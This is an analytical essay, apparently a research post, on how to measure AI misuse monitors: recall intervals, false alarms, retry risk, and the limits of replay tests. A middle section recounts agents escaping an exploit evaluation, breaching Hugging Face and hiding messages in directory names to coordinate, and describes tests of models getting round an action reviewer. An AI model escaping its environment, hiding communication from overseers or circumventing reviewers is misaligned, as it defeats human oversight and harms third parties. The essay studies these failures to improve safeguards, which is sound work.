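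It therefore makes sense for a developer to let the first stage flag far more than should be blocked. Sharma and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, and as a result it sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. Refusing all of that traffic would have made the product nearly unusable.

A simulation of a two-stage monitor has to run both stages in order. If a tester runs only the reasoning monitor over a flagged set, the results will include blocks on conversations that this monitor would never have received in the product.

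The two published recall figures for the ChatGPT agent monitor, 0.960 for the topical classifier and 0.838 for the reasoning monitor, are not enough to work out the recall of the whole system. Even if both applied to the same 1,000 dangerous cases, the answer would depend on how many cases both missed. The topical classifier would miss 40, and the reasoning monitor, if it saw all 1,000, would miss 162. If the 40 were all among the 162, the system would miss 162 and its recall would be 0.838. If the two groups did not overlap, it would miss 202 and its recall would be 0.798. If the errors were independent, its recall would be 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.804.

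The published figures don't support such a narrow range, because OpenAI measured them on different data. It tested the topical classifier on content that resembled ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels of biological or non-biological, and the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard, expert-labelled set. Most of the biology in ordinary traffic is presumably harmless, so the topical classifier's recall on dangerous biology could be quite different from the 0.960 measured on that content. It could be higher, because detailed laboratory instructions are full of biological terms, or lower, because attackers have a reason to disguise the subject.

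How to combine the two stages also depends on how OpenAI collected the hard cases. If it drew them only from content that the topical classifier had already forwarded to the reasoning monitor, then 0.838 is the monitor's recall on what it actually receives. Multiplying 0.838 by the topical classifier's recall on dangerous content would then give the combined recall without assuming independence, but the card does not give the topical classifier's recall on that content.

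The real figure could even be above 0.838. ChatGPT agent's monitor checks several points in every turn of a conversation, so it has many chances to catch dangerous material and may catch it in an answer after missing the request. OpenAI's figures measure how well each stage classifies individual test examples. Measuring how often the whole system would block would require replaying complete conversations through both stages.

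### From a flag to a stopped answer

A simulated test treats a score above the threshold as a block. In a running product, other software has to act on the score and can fail to do so.

During Anthropic's bug bounty, one report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but an error in Anthropic's deployment let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

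The system should have stopped the answer at *t*\*, where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, but the user could read on to *t*\* + 128. Those 128 extra tokens are a little under 100 words of English, enough for a list of ingredients with weights. A simulated blocking test would have counted these conversations as caught, because the classifier's scores were right and the tester would have assumed that the text stopped at *t*\*. Sharma and colleagues learned of the error only because people were attacking the running system, and they concluded that developers need to evaluate the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

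Occasional failures also matter when recall is very high. OpenAI lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages of the ChatGPT agent monitor, which presumably means they nearly always run and return a verdict. At a recall of 0.838, one failed check in a thousand would barely change the number of misses. But if a monitor had a recall of 99.9% and its system let content through whenever a check failed, the same failure rate would roughly double the misses.

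Delay can have a similar effect. If a monitor flags an answer after the user has read it, as some of OpenAI's asynchronous monitoring may, a replay will still record an alarm. Whether that alarm counts as a block depends on what the developer could still withhold.

### What happens after the first block

Even a faithful simulation can't show what would have happened after the first block. In the fifth turn of the bakery's stored conversation, the customer asks for the full recipe on one card, having just received the baking time. If the monitor had blocked turn 4, the customer might instead have given up, complained, reworded the question or opened a new chat.

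In a simulated test, a miss is better evidence than a catch of how a conversation would have ended with the monitor on. When the monitor never blocks, the simulated conversation is the same as the real one, so the tester knows how it ended. In the o3 and o4-mini test, the monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations. For the other 305, the tester knows only that the monitor would have blocked at least once. If the red-teamers' flags were right, at least 4 of the 309 attempts would have produced an unsafe answer with the monitor on. The test can't put an upper limit on that number, because it doesn't show how often a blocked attacker would succeed on a later try.

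The 98.7% is therefore not the share of attackers who would have gone away without what they wanted.

### Would OpenAI's safeguards have prevented the Hugging Face breach?

In September 2026 OpenAI made a much bigger claim based on a similar kind of test. Two months earlier, its models had been working as agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the evaluation with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. In its announcement *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident".

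Some of the evidence in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* comes from scoring stored material. OpenAI found that the classifiers it uses against dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the high-risk answers from ExploitGym. It also tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on stored runs from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

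Other evidence comes from new runs, which, unlike stored transcripts, let models behave differently. When OpenAI gave models the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, instead of its sparser research setup, their tendency to compromise systems outside their task could drop to less than 1% of its previous level.

In its technical report, OpenAI headed this evidence with the claim that the production guardrails would have "detected" the incident as unsafe. By September, "detected" had become "prevented", which is a considerably stronger claim and depends on some assumptions that the tests did not check.

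One assumption is that a flag would have led to a stop. During the real incident, warnings often did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* mentions a June alert that did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board.

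The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because those warnings went to people, while OpenAI's production classifiers can block automatically. Auto-review is a less clear case because it either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it, and an unattended evaluation may have no user to ask.

"Prevented" also implies that the agents would not have found a way around the block. They had already recovered from one setback. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed a route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, the package manager the agents had used to exchange messages and reach the internet. By 8 July the agents had found a new way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board by hiding messages in directory names. Since they shared discoveries on the board, one agent that got past a safeguard could have told the others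 how.

This makes it hard to interpret "most of the dangerous actions". If the attack depended on a step that auto-review would have blocked and the agents could not replace, catching most actions would have been more than enough. If the agents could have kept trying until something got through, catching most might not have been enough. A replay can't distinguish between these cases, because no safeguard of this kind blocked an agent's actions in the stored runs.

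OpenAI has since tested this directly on other models. One evaluation in *Path to Astra* starts the model just after auto-review has rejected an action. The model fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra, its newest model at the time, never tried to circumvent auto-review. A replay lacks this kind of evidence, but Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

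A second evaluation used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted decoy targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol had played a smaller part in the incident than an internal research model. OpenAI ran this evaluation with its safeguards in observation-only mode, so it shows what the models attempted but not how they would have reacted to a block.

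The most awkward assumption is that OpenAI could have run ExploitGym with the safeguards on. OpenAI runs such evaluations without blocking classifiers because it wants to measure what its models can do. The assigned task was to develop attacks, and the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers. Blocking would probably have stopped much of the evaluation before any agent reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's claim may well be true for this reason, but the safeguards would then have prevented the incident by preventing the evaluation. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the safeguards can tell authorised security research from an attack on another company.

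The technical report also claims that OpenAI's current monitoring of its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI substantially expanded this monitoring after the incident. For its investigation, it also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. If those improvements went into the current monitor, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it, so the result benefits from hindsight. The claim about production safeguards "at the time" avoids this problem if OpenAI tested them as they were in July.

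OpenAI could check the stronger claim by giving the same research model the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment. The production safeguards would actually block, and the agents could continue after each block. If the evaluation stopped within minutes, that would support "prevented", but it would also confirm that the safeguards and the evaluation cannot run together. If the agents kept working, OpenAI would learn what they tried next.

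## What the recall figure says about misses and false alarms

OpenAI's 98.7% recall figure for o3 and o4-mini is based on 309 flagged conversations, of which the monitor missed only four. If the same red-teamers had worked another thousand hours, they would have flagged different conversations, and the monitor might have missed two or seven. A confidence interval shows how far the true miss rate could plausibly be from the observed rate because of this chance variation.

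For rare events, statisticians often use the exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the miss rate *p* at which a test of 309 conversations would produce 4 misses or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(309, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)³⁰⁹⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over *i* = 0 to 4

The lower limit is the miss rate at which the test would produce 4 misses or more only 2.5% of the time. The two limits are about 0.35% and 3.3%, so the 95% interval for recall runs from about 96.7% to 99.6%. The monitor might miss as few as one such conversation in 280 or as many as one in 30. Heidecke said 99% would not be good enough, and that figure is inside the interval, so the test can't show whether the monitor's recall is above or below it.

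OpenAI published no interval for this result, although it did for its capability tests in the same system card. It calculated those intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the recorded results many times and measures how much the score varies. OpenAI warns that its version can give intervals that are too narrow for very small datasets, especially when pass rates are near 0% or 100%. The monitor's 98.7% recall is in that range. If the monitor had missed nothing, no resample would have contained a miss, and a simple bootstrap would have put the uncertainty at zero.

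Four misses are also too few to give convincing evidence that a new version of the monitor is better, even if it catches everything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that comparing versions on the same questions is more powerful than comparing averages. Suppose, then, that OpenAI reran the same 309 conversations and the new version caught all of them. The versions would disagree on four conversations, all in the new one's favour. If the versions were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the same one 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. Researchers conventionally want this below 5%, which would take at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

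### If the monitor had missed nothing

A perfect score still leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided upper limit on the miss rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Under an approximation known as the rule of three, no misses in 309 conversations would put the upper limit on the miss rate at just under 1%. That result would support a claim of about 99% recall, but no higher.

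*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to public sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%, and with 2,100 prompts the limit is 0.14%. The paper also calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test with 313 prompts will find none 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

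A test of this kind is far too small to support Heidecke's other figure, one in 100,000. That would take about 300,000 unsafe conversations with no misses. OpenAI's campaign produced 309 in roughly a thousand hours, and at that rate red-teamers would need nearly a million hours. A developer could generate the conversations by machine instead, but many would be variations on one another, and the formula assumes they are independent.

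The sample size, *n*, can be smaller than the number of rows in a spreadsheet. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a test that wrongly admitted none of 20 components, giving an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate. Splitting the same components by operating regime gave 54 cases, also with no errors, and lowered the limit to 5.4%. The paper treats the finer count as descriptive and bases its safety claim on the 20 components. Using the 54 cases would seem to cut the possible error rate by more than half, even though nothing new had been tested.

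### Conversations that share a prompt or a person

The 309 flagged conversations are probably not independent. Red-teamers reuse successful attacks with small changes, so a monitor that misses one version will probably miss the next.

Sorokoletova and colleagues describe some of the conversations in their student data as "branching trajectories" from a common first prompt. They kept only one conversation per attack, which removes some of the dependence between conversations. But the remaining 597 conversations came from 48 students, about 12 each, and one person's attacks tend to resemble one another.

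Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect. Suppose the set consists of clusters of *m* conversations, where a cluster might be one person's work or all the variants of one attack. Let *r* be the correlation between misses within a cluster. If *r* is 0, a miss tells us nothing about the other conversations in the cluster, and if *r* is 1, the monitor either catches the whole cluster or misses all of it. The variance of the measured miss rate is then

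*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of conversations by it gives the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information.

With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 309 conversations carry about as much information as 84 independent ones. The observed miss rate corresponds to about one miss in 84, and the exact interval for that result includes recall as low as 93.5%. The published recall would still be 98.7%, but the miss rate could be as high as 6.5%, about twice the earlier upper limit.

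These values of *m* and *r* are only illustrative, but a much weaker correlation can have a similar effect if the clusters are large. OpenAI's later campaign on ChatGPT agent had 16 biosafety red-teamers. If 16 people had produced the 309 conversations, each would have contributed about 19, and a correlation of only 0.1 would make the set equivalent to about 110 independent conversations.

Evaluations of language models often understate uncertainty by similar amounts. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. A design effect of 3.7 falls within that range, because it multiplies the standard error by its square root, 1.9. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which accounting for repeated samples of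 the same question more than tripled the standard error. Neither finding is about monitors, so neither establishes the right correction for OpenAI's set.

OpenAI could partly address this by publishing the number of red-teamers, the number of distinct attacks, and which red-teamers and attacks produced the four misses. If all four came from a single attack, that would suggest one gap in the monitor, which OpenAI might be able to fix. Four unrelated misses would suggest several gaps, and probably more that nobody had found. OpenAI could then calculate a confidence interval for recall by resampling whole red-teamers instead of single conversations, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with whole questions instead of single paraphrases. With so few misses, the interval would still be rough.

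### What the interval does not cover

All of these intervals describe how much the result would vary if similar people attacked in a similar way and flagged conversations by the same standard. They do not cover a change in who attacks or how. Even if 30,900 conversations and 400 misses narrowed the interval to a few tenths of a percentage point, OpenAI might still know little about the monitor's recall on other kinds of conversation.

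Monitors can do well on one kind of attack and fail on another. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes tests that the AI safety organisation CeSIA ran on several commercial and open monitoring products in early 2025. One product did well against elaborate attacks but caught 0% of harmful requests in simple encodings. Some products flagged a harmful request inside a jailbreak but missed the same request when it was asked plainly. They also flagged harmless requests written as jailbreaks, such as one for a hot chocolate recipe.

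A product that has learned to recognise the style of an attack rather than the danger in it might do very well on a red-team set, because red-teamers usually need a jailbreak to get an unsafe answer. OpenAI's monitor is less likely to have this fault because it is a reasoning model working from written policies, but a test on flagged conversations alone can't rule it out. The test set would also need to include harmless requests written in the form of jailbreaks.

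A change of threat can have the same effect as a change of attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. In others, a harmful instruction reached the agent through a tool, such as an email it was reading. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both kinds of transcript, but those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52 when the instruction came through a tool. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

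The interval also can't show whether the same conversations are missed each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small language model agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs on only 92.5% of prompts. That study concerned a model's refusals, but a reasoning monitor can also vary from run to run. Four misses could mean that the monitor always misses four conversations, or that it misses each of forty one time in ten. Both give an expected recall of 98.7%, but in the second case an attacker who keeps resending the same request could get any of forty conversations past the monitor, instead of only four.

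### Fragments and complete answers

Recall counts every miss equally, even though one missed conversation might contain a vague sentence that a textbook would also provide, and another might contain a complete and correct set of instructions.

Suppose that 300 of the 309 flagged conversations contain only fragments, and that experts give each a weight of 1. The other nine contain complete answers, each with a weight of 50, so the weights add up to 750. A severity-weighted recall is the share of this total that the monitor catches:

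| The four misses | Ordinary recall | Severity-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| four fragments | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| three fragments and one complete answer | 98.7% | 92.9% |
| four complete answers | 98.7% | 73.3% |

The weights are invented, and biologists would no doubt disagree about them. A developer could avoid this dispute by reporting recall separately for each level of severity, but that would reveal that the test provides little evidence about the worst cases. Even if the monitor caught all nine complete answers, its miss rate for such answers could still be as high as 28%, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit.

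*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, includes severity in its definition of a successful attack. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. Such attacks are rare, so estimates of their rate are uncertain. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older design and one in about 198,000 queries to the final system. The rate fell by nearly three quarters, but the old rate would give only 3.7 expected vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably more robust, but these two counts are not enough to establish it.

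The importance of a miss also depends on what else the attacker has obtained. In Anthropic's 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which a dangerous project has several steps and an attacker needs help with each. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated misses.

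The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, a simplification Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If a jailbreak works on step one because the monitor can't detect a certain disguise, it may well work on the other nine. If the steps were perfectly correlated, the chance of getting all ten past the monitor would be 60%, a hundred times higher than if they were independent. Correlation between misses therefore widens the interval and makes each miss more dangerous.

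A catch can also be less useful than it appears if the flag comes too late. Pramod and colleagues divide recall into early, timely and late flags, where a timely flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. Their monitors did well by ordinary measures on tasks that a user had split into parts, but all of them were poor at raising the first flag in this window. For example, ordinary recall would credit a monitor that flagged an agent for emailing stolen data even if the email had already gone out and couldn't be retrieved.

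### Choosing a threshold

A developer can easily reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's prototype had many false alarms, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

For a product, a developer can decide first how many false alarms are acceptable and then choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. Anthropic did this for its chemical-weapons classifiers, which had two thresholds, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. The researchers set three limits:

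- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than without the classifiers on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals

The limits are looser on the last two sets, so the recall depends on the mix of harmless conversations as well as on the set of attacks. A different mix would give different thresholds and a different recall for the same classifiers.

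Pramod and colleagues also report recall with false alarms capped, but at 10% of harmless transcripts. That may be reasonable for comparing monitors in a benchmark where a flag leads to an audit. Anthropic calibrated its 2026 classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a limit a hundred times stricter. A monitor that catches nearly everything at 10% might catch far less at 0.1%, and only its recall at 0.1% would be much use for judging how it would perform on a chatbot with millions of users.

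A good measure for this purpose, proposed in a comment on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, is recall on very harmful questions that the main model would actually answer, measured at a very low false positive rate on real traffic. The commenter was not worried about false alarms on harmless questions in jailbreak form, since harmless users don't use jailbreaks. The team behind the post replied that some do, for instance when writing fiction. Both may be right, because false alarms for a few fiction writers would barely change the rate for all traffic, even though they would affect those writers.

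OpenAI's ChatGPT agent results come closer to giving a false positive rate than the o3 test does, but still don't include one. OpenAI's *chatgpt agent* system card explains that the company prioritized high recall, even where that lowered precision, and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. The card doesn't give the share of harmless cases in the reasoning monitor's test. If half were harmless, the monitor's recall of 83.8% and precision of 64.7% imply that it blocked about 46% of them. If three quarters were harmless, it blocked about 15%. Either way, the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because OpenAI deliberately chose borderline cases for the test.

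### Refusals in real traffic

Anthropic has published more about false alarms in real use than OpenAI. Its figures appear to fall steeply from 2025 to 2026:

| Classifiers | Published | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| prototype | 2025 | about 44% |
| improved version, same subjects | 2025 | about 1.74% |
| chemical-weapons version | 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
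| older design, retrained | 2026 | 0.073% |
| single classifier reading question and answer together | 2026 | 0.038% |
| two-stage system | 2026 | 0.036% |
| final system | 2026 | 0.050% |

The drop from 1.74% to 0.38 percentage points, both reported by Sharma and colleagues, is hard to interpret. The second figure comes from a system that covered only chemical weapons, and a system with fewer forbidden subjects has fewer opportunities for false alarms. It also comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it corresponds to 19 extra refusals. If those were simply 19 newly refused conversations, the exact 95% interval would run from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

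Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Most of that apparent improvement came before the new architecture, since the older design refused only 0.073% when it was retrained and recalibrated for the new paper. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its advantages were that it needed less computation and probably resisted attacks better.

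The two papers also use different units, since the 0.38 is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each query in a ten-query conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.5% of such conversations would contain at least one refusal. False alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the difference in units could still explain much of the improvement.

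A low average can also hide a high rate for some users. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and accounted for all 0.38 points, the classifiers would refuse 38% of chemistry conversations. This assumption is extreme, but the 2025 paper reports that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. In the 2026 work, a low-compute classifier that uses the main model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although all of them had the same 0.1% refusal rate on general chat.

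### When most blocks are mistakes

None of the production figures in the table is strictly a false positive rate, because nobody reports checking which of the refused queries were harmless. But unsafe requests are presumably so rare that nearly all refusals are false alarms.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which one in 100,000 is unsafe, and its monitor has a recall of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

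- Of the 100 unsafe conversations, the monitor blocks about 99.
- Of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, it blocks about 10,000.
- About 99 of the 10,099 blocks are correct, so precision is about 1%.

In general, if *π* is the share of unsafe conversations, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *πR* / [*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

When unsafe conversations are this rare, recall hardly affects precision. Perfect recall would raise the number of correct blocks from 99 to 100 and leave precision at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate would raise precision to 9% at a rate of 0.01% and to about 50% at 0.001%. This is why Pramod and colleagues do not use F1 scores, which depend on how common harmful cases are. Misuse is much more common in a benchmark designed to study it than in real traffic.

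The figure of one unsafe query in 100,000 is an assumption, and developers do not publish the real share. For Anthropic's final system, though, the 0.05% refusal rate limits the share of refusals that can be correct. If one query in 100,000 is unsafe and the system catches all of them, 2% of its refusals are correct. If one in 10,000 is unsafe, 20% are. Most refusals would be mistakes in both cases.

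A monitor with a precision of 1% can still be useful. About one in 100 blocked conversations is unsafe, compared with one in 100,000 of all conversations, so a blocked conversation is about a thousand times as likely to be unsafe as an average one. A developer might reasonably accept a hundred annoyed users for each dangerous answer stopped when the subject is biological weapons, but the same ratio would be hard to defend for mild insults.

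### What this means for human reviewers

OpenAI relies on human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt, and for ChatGPT agent the reviewers include experts on biological threats. In the example, they would have to review about 10,100 blocked conversations a day. At five minutes each, this would take around 840 hours and require 105 people working eight-hour days. Each person would read about 96 conversations a day and find roughly one that was unsafe.

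Reviewers who see a false alarm 99 times out of 100 may come to expect one. If they wrongly dismissed a tenth of the real cases, they would miss about ten a day, while the monitor misses only one or two. The monitor would still have blocked the dangerous answers before review, but the users would keep their accounts. A developer in this position would gain more from improving review than from raising recall from 98.7% to 99.7%.

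*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes ranking a monitor's alarms for human review. This saves reviewers time and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force. But if there are more alarms than reviewers can read, a mistake in the ranking could leave a real case unread.

Looking at several conversations from the same user can help much more, at least in theory. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious, and reviewers examine only users whose two conversations were both blocked. If the monitor's errors were independent, only one harmless user in a million would be blocked twice, and about 91% of the users under review would be malicious. But a virologist whose work triggers one false alarm is more likely to trigger another. If a harmless user who has been blocked once has a 20% chance of being blocked again, only about 5% of the users under review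 would be malicious.

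## What changes when a blocked user can try again

In its threat model for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI identifies persistent probing for dangerous biology as the main way people would try to cause severe harm with its models, and estimates that success would take weeks or months. A simulated blocking test stops at the first block, which might come on the first day of such an attack.

OpenAI's evidence about slow attacks also comes from a short test. In these attacks, users ask for slightly more detail each time or combine harmless-looking answers from several sessions. OpenAI considers this risk low because novices gained little from the agent in the test, but each novice took only a single 60-minute quiz with it, after at least a day of getting to know it.

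### The simplest retry model

Let *q* be the probability that one attempt gets a dangerous answer past the monitor. Suppose *q* is the same for every attempt, whatever happened before. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

OpenAI's test of o3 and o4-mini found 4 misses in 309 conversations, which gives a *q* of about 1.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 12% after 10 attempts and 73% after 100, and it passes 50% at the 54th attempt. Someone who made ten attempts a day would probably succeed within six days.

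The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.35% to 3.3%. A user's chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts would be about 30% at the low end and 96% at the high end.

Better recall delays a user's success but does not prevent it. With a recall of 99.9%, the chance of having succeeded at least once would pass one half at attempt 693. A program could make that many attempts much more easily than a person typing them.

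### When the second attempt is like the first

The model treats each attempt as independent, which may be badly wrong. Suppose that four of the 309 requests always get past the monitor and the other 305 never do. The users with those four requests succeed on their first attempt, the others never succeed, and retrying leaves the overall success rate at 1.3%.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the success probability vary from request to request, following a Beta distribution. This distribution has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The chance that at least one of *N* attempts at a request succeeds is

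1 − Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *N*) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large *N* this is close to

1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*), with *C* = Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)

The value of *α* determines how much a user gains by persisting. Each time the number of attempts doubles, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls by half if *α* is 1, but by only 7% if *α* is 0.1. A low *α* means that most requests have almost no chance of succeeding, while a few have a good chance.

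Here is what happens to four monitors that all miss 4 in 309 on the first attempt:

| How the chance of a miss varies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same for every request | 1.3% | 12% | 73% | almost 100% |
| Beta distribution, *α* = 1 | 1.3% | 12% | 57% | 93% |
| Beta distribution, *α* = 0.1 | 1.3% | 8% | 24% | 39% |
| four requests always pass, the rest never | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

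OpenAI's description suggests that it ran the monitor once on each conversation. If so, its test can't distinguish between these rows, because a single run per conversation can be used to estimate the average chance of a miss but not how that chance varies around the average.

Feng and colleagues estimate *α* and *β* by making several attempts at each request. In a simulation with 159 requests, ten attempts at each gave a clearly better estimate than five, and 50 were nearly as good as 1,000. In experiments on real models, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that the estimates hold only for the set of requests and the attack method used.

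Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often by the fifteenth. The same could happen with monitors. Suppose monitor A always misses the same 1% of requests, while monitor B has a 0.5% chance of missing any request each time it is tried. On a single attempt, B has the better recall, 99.5% against 99%. After ten attempts at each request, 4.9% of requests have got past B, but still only 1% have got past A.

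A blocked user who tries again usually changes the wording and gets a new answer from the main model, so a good test of retries would need several new attempts at each request. OpenAI could also run its monitor 50 times on each of the 309 conversations. These roughly 15,000 checks would cost little compared with a thousand hours of red-teaming, but they would only measure how much the monitor's verdict varies on identical text.

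### Users who keep changing the request

Some users switch to a different request after each block. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query *i* its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the harmful output. If a user sends *n* different queries once each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the user draws each query at random from a large pool, averaging this over many users gives exactly the simple retry formula, with *q* as the average of all the *p*ᵢ. The simple model is therefore right for someone who starts afresh each time, even if the queries differ greatly, but wrong for someone who keeps sending the same query. A person who needs a particular answer but varies the wording is somewhere between the two.

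Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they generated 100,000 queries and estimated how likely each query was to get harmful information from a model. They then took a small sample of the queries, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities (after taking logarithms twice), and extended the line to a much larger number of queries.

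Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. This is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but too imprecise to determine how many retries a monitor can withstand. If the forecast for *q* is 1%, the true value could be 0.1% or 10%. The chance of at least one success would pass one half after 693 attempts at 0.1%, but after seven at 10%.

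They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single query is likely to work. A developer who tried each query once might see no failures and still face a high risk once the model receives many more queries.

These forecasts cover the model's own answers, but a developer could apply the method to a monitor's misses. Either way, the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

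### Why the miss rate is not the chance of success

Using 4/309 as *q* makes the arithmetic easy, but a flagged conversation is not the same thing as an attempt. In all 309 conversations, the red-teamer had already got an unsafe answer from the main model. An ordinary attempt has to get past the main model's refusals as well:

*q* = (chance that the main model gives an unsafe answer) × (chance that the monitor misses it)

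OpenAI reported that the model in ChatGPT agent, on its own, gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time on difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. In a separate test, the reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of unsafe cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a *q* of about 2%. Under the simple model, the chance of at least one success passes one half after about 35 attempts.

On another set of risky prompts, which resembled real traffic, the model gave an unsafe answer only 3.1% of the time. That makes *q* about 0.5% and moves the halfway point to 138 attempts. Using the monitor's 16.2% miss rate alone would wrongly put it at four attempts.

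These products are rough because the two factors come from different test sets. Multiplying them is also accurate only if a prompt that gets past the main model is no more likely than others to get past the monitor. If the same disguise works on both, *q* is higher than the product.

A developer can also lower *q* by making the model refuse more often, without improving the monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If everything else stayed the same, that increase in refusals would cut *q* by a factor of nearly five.

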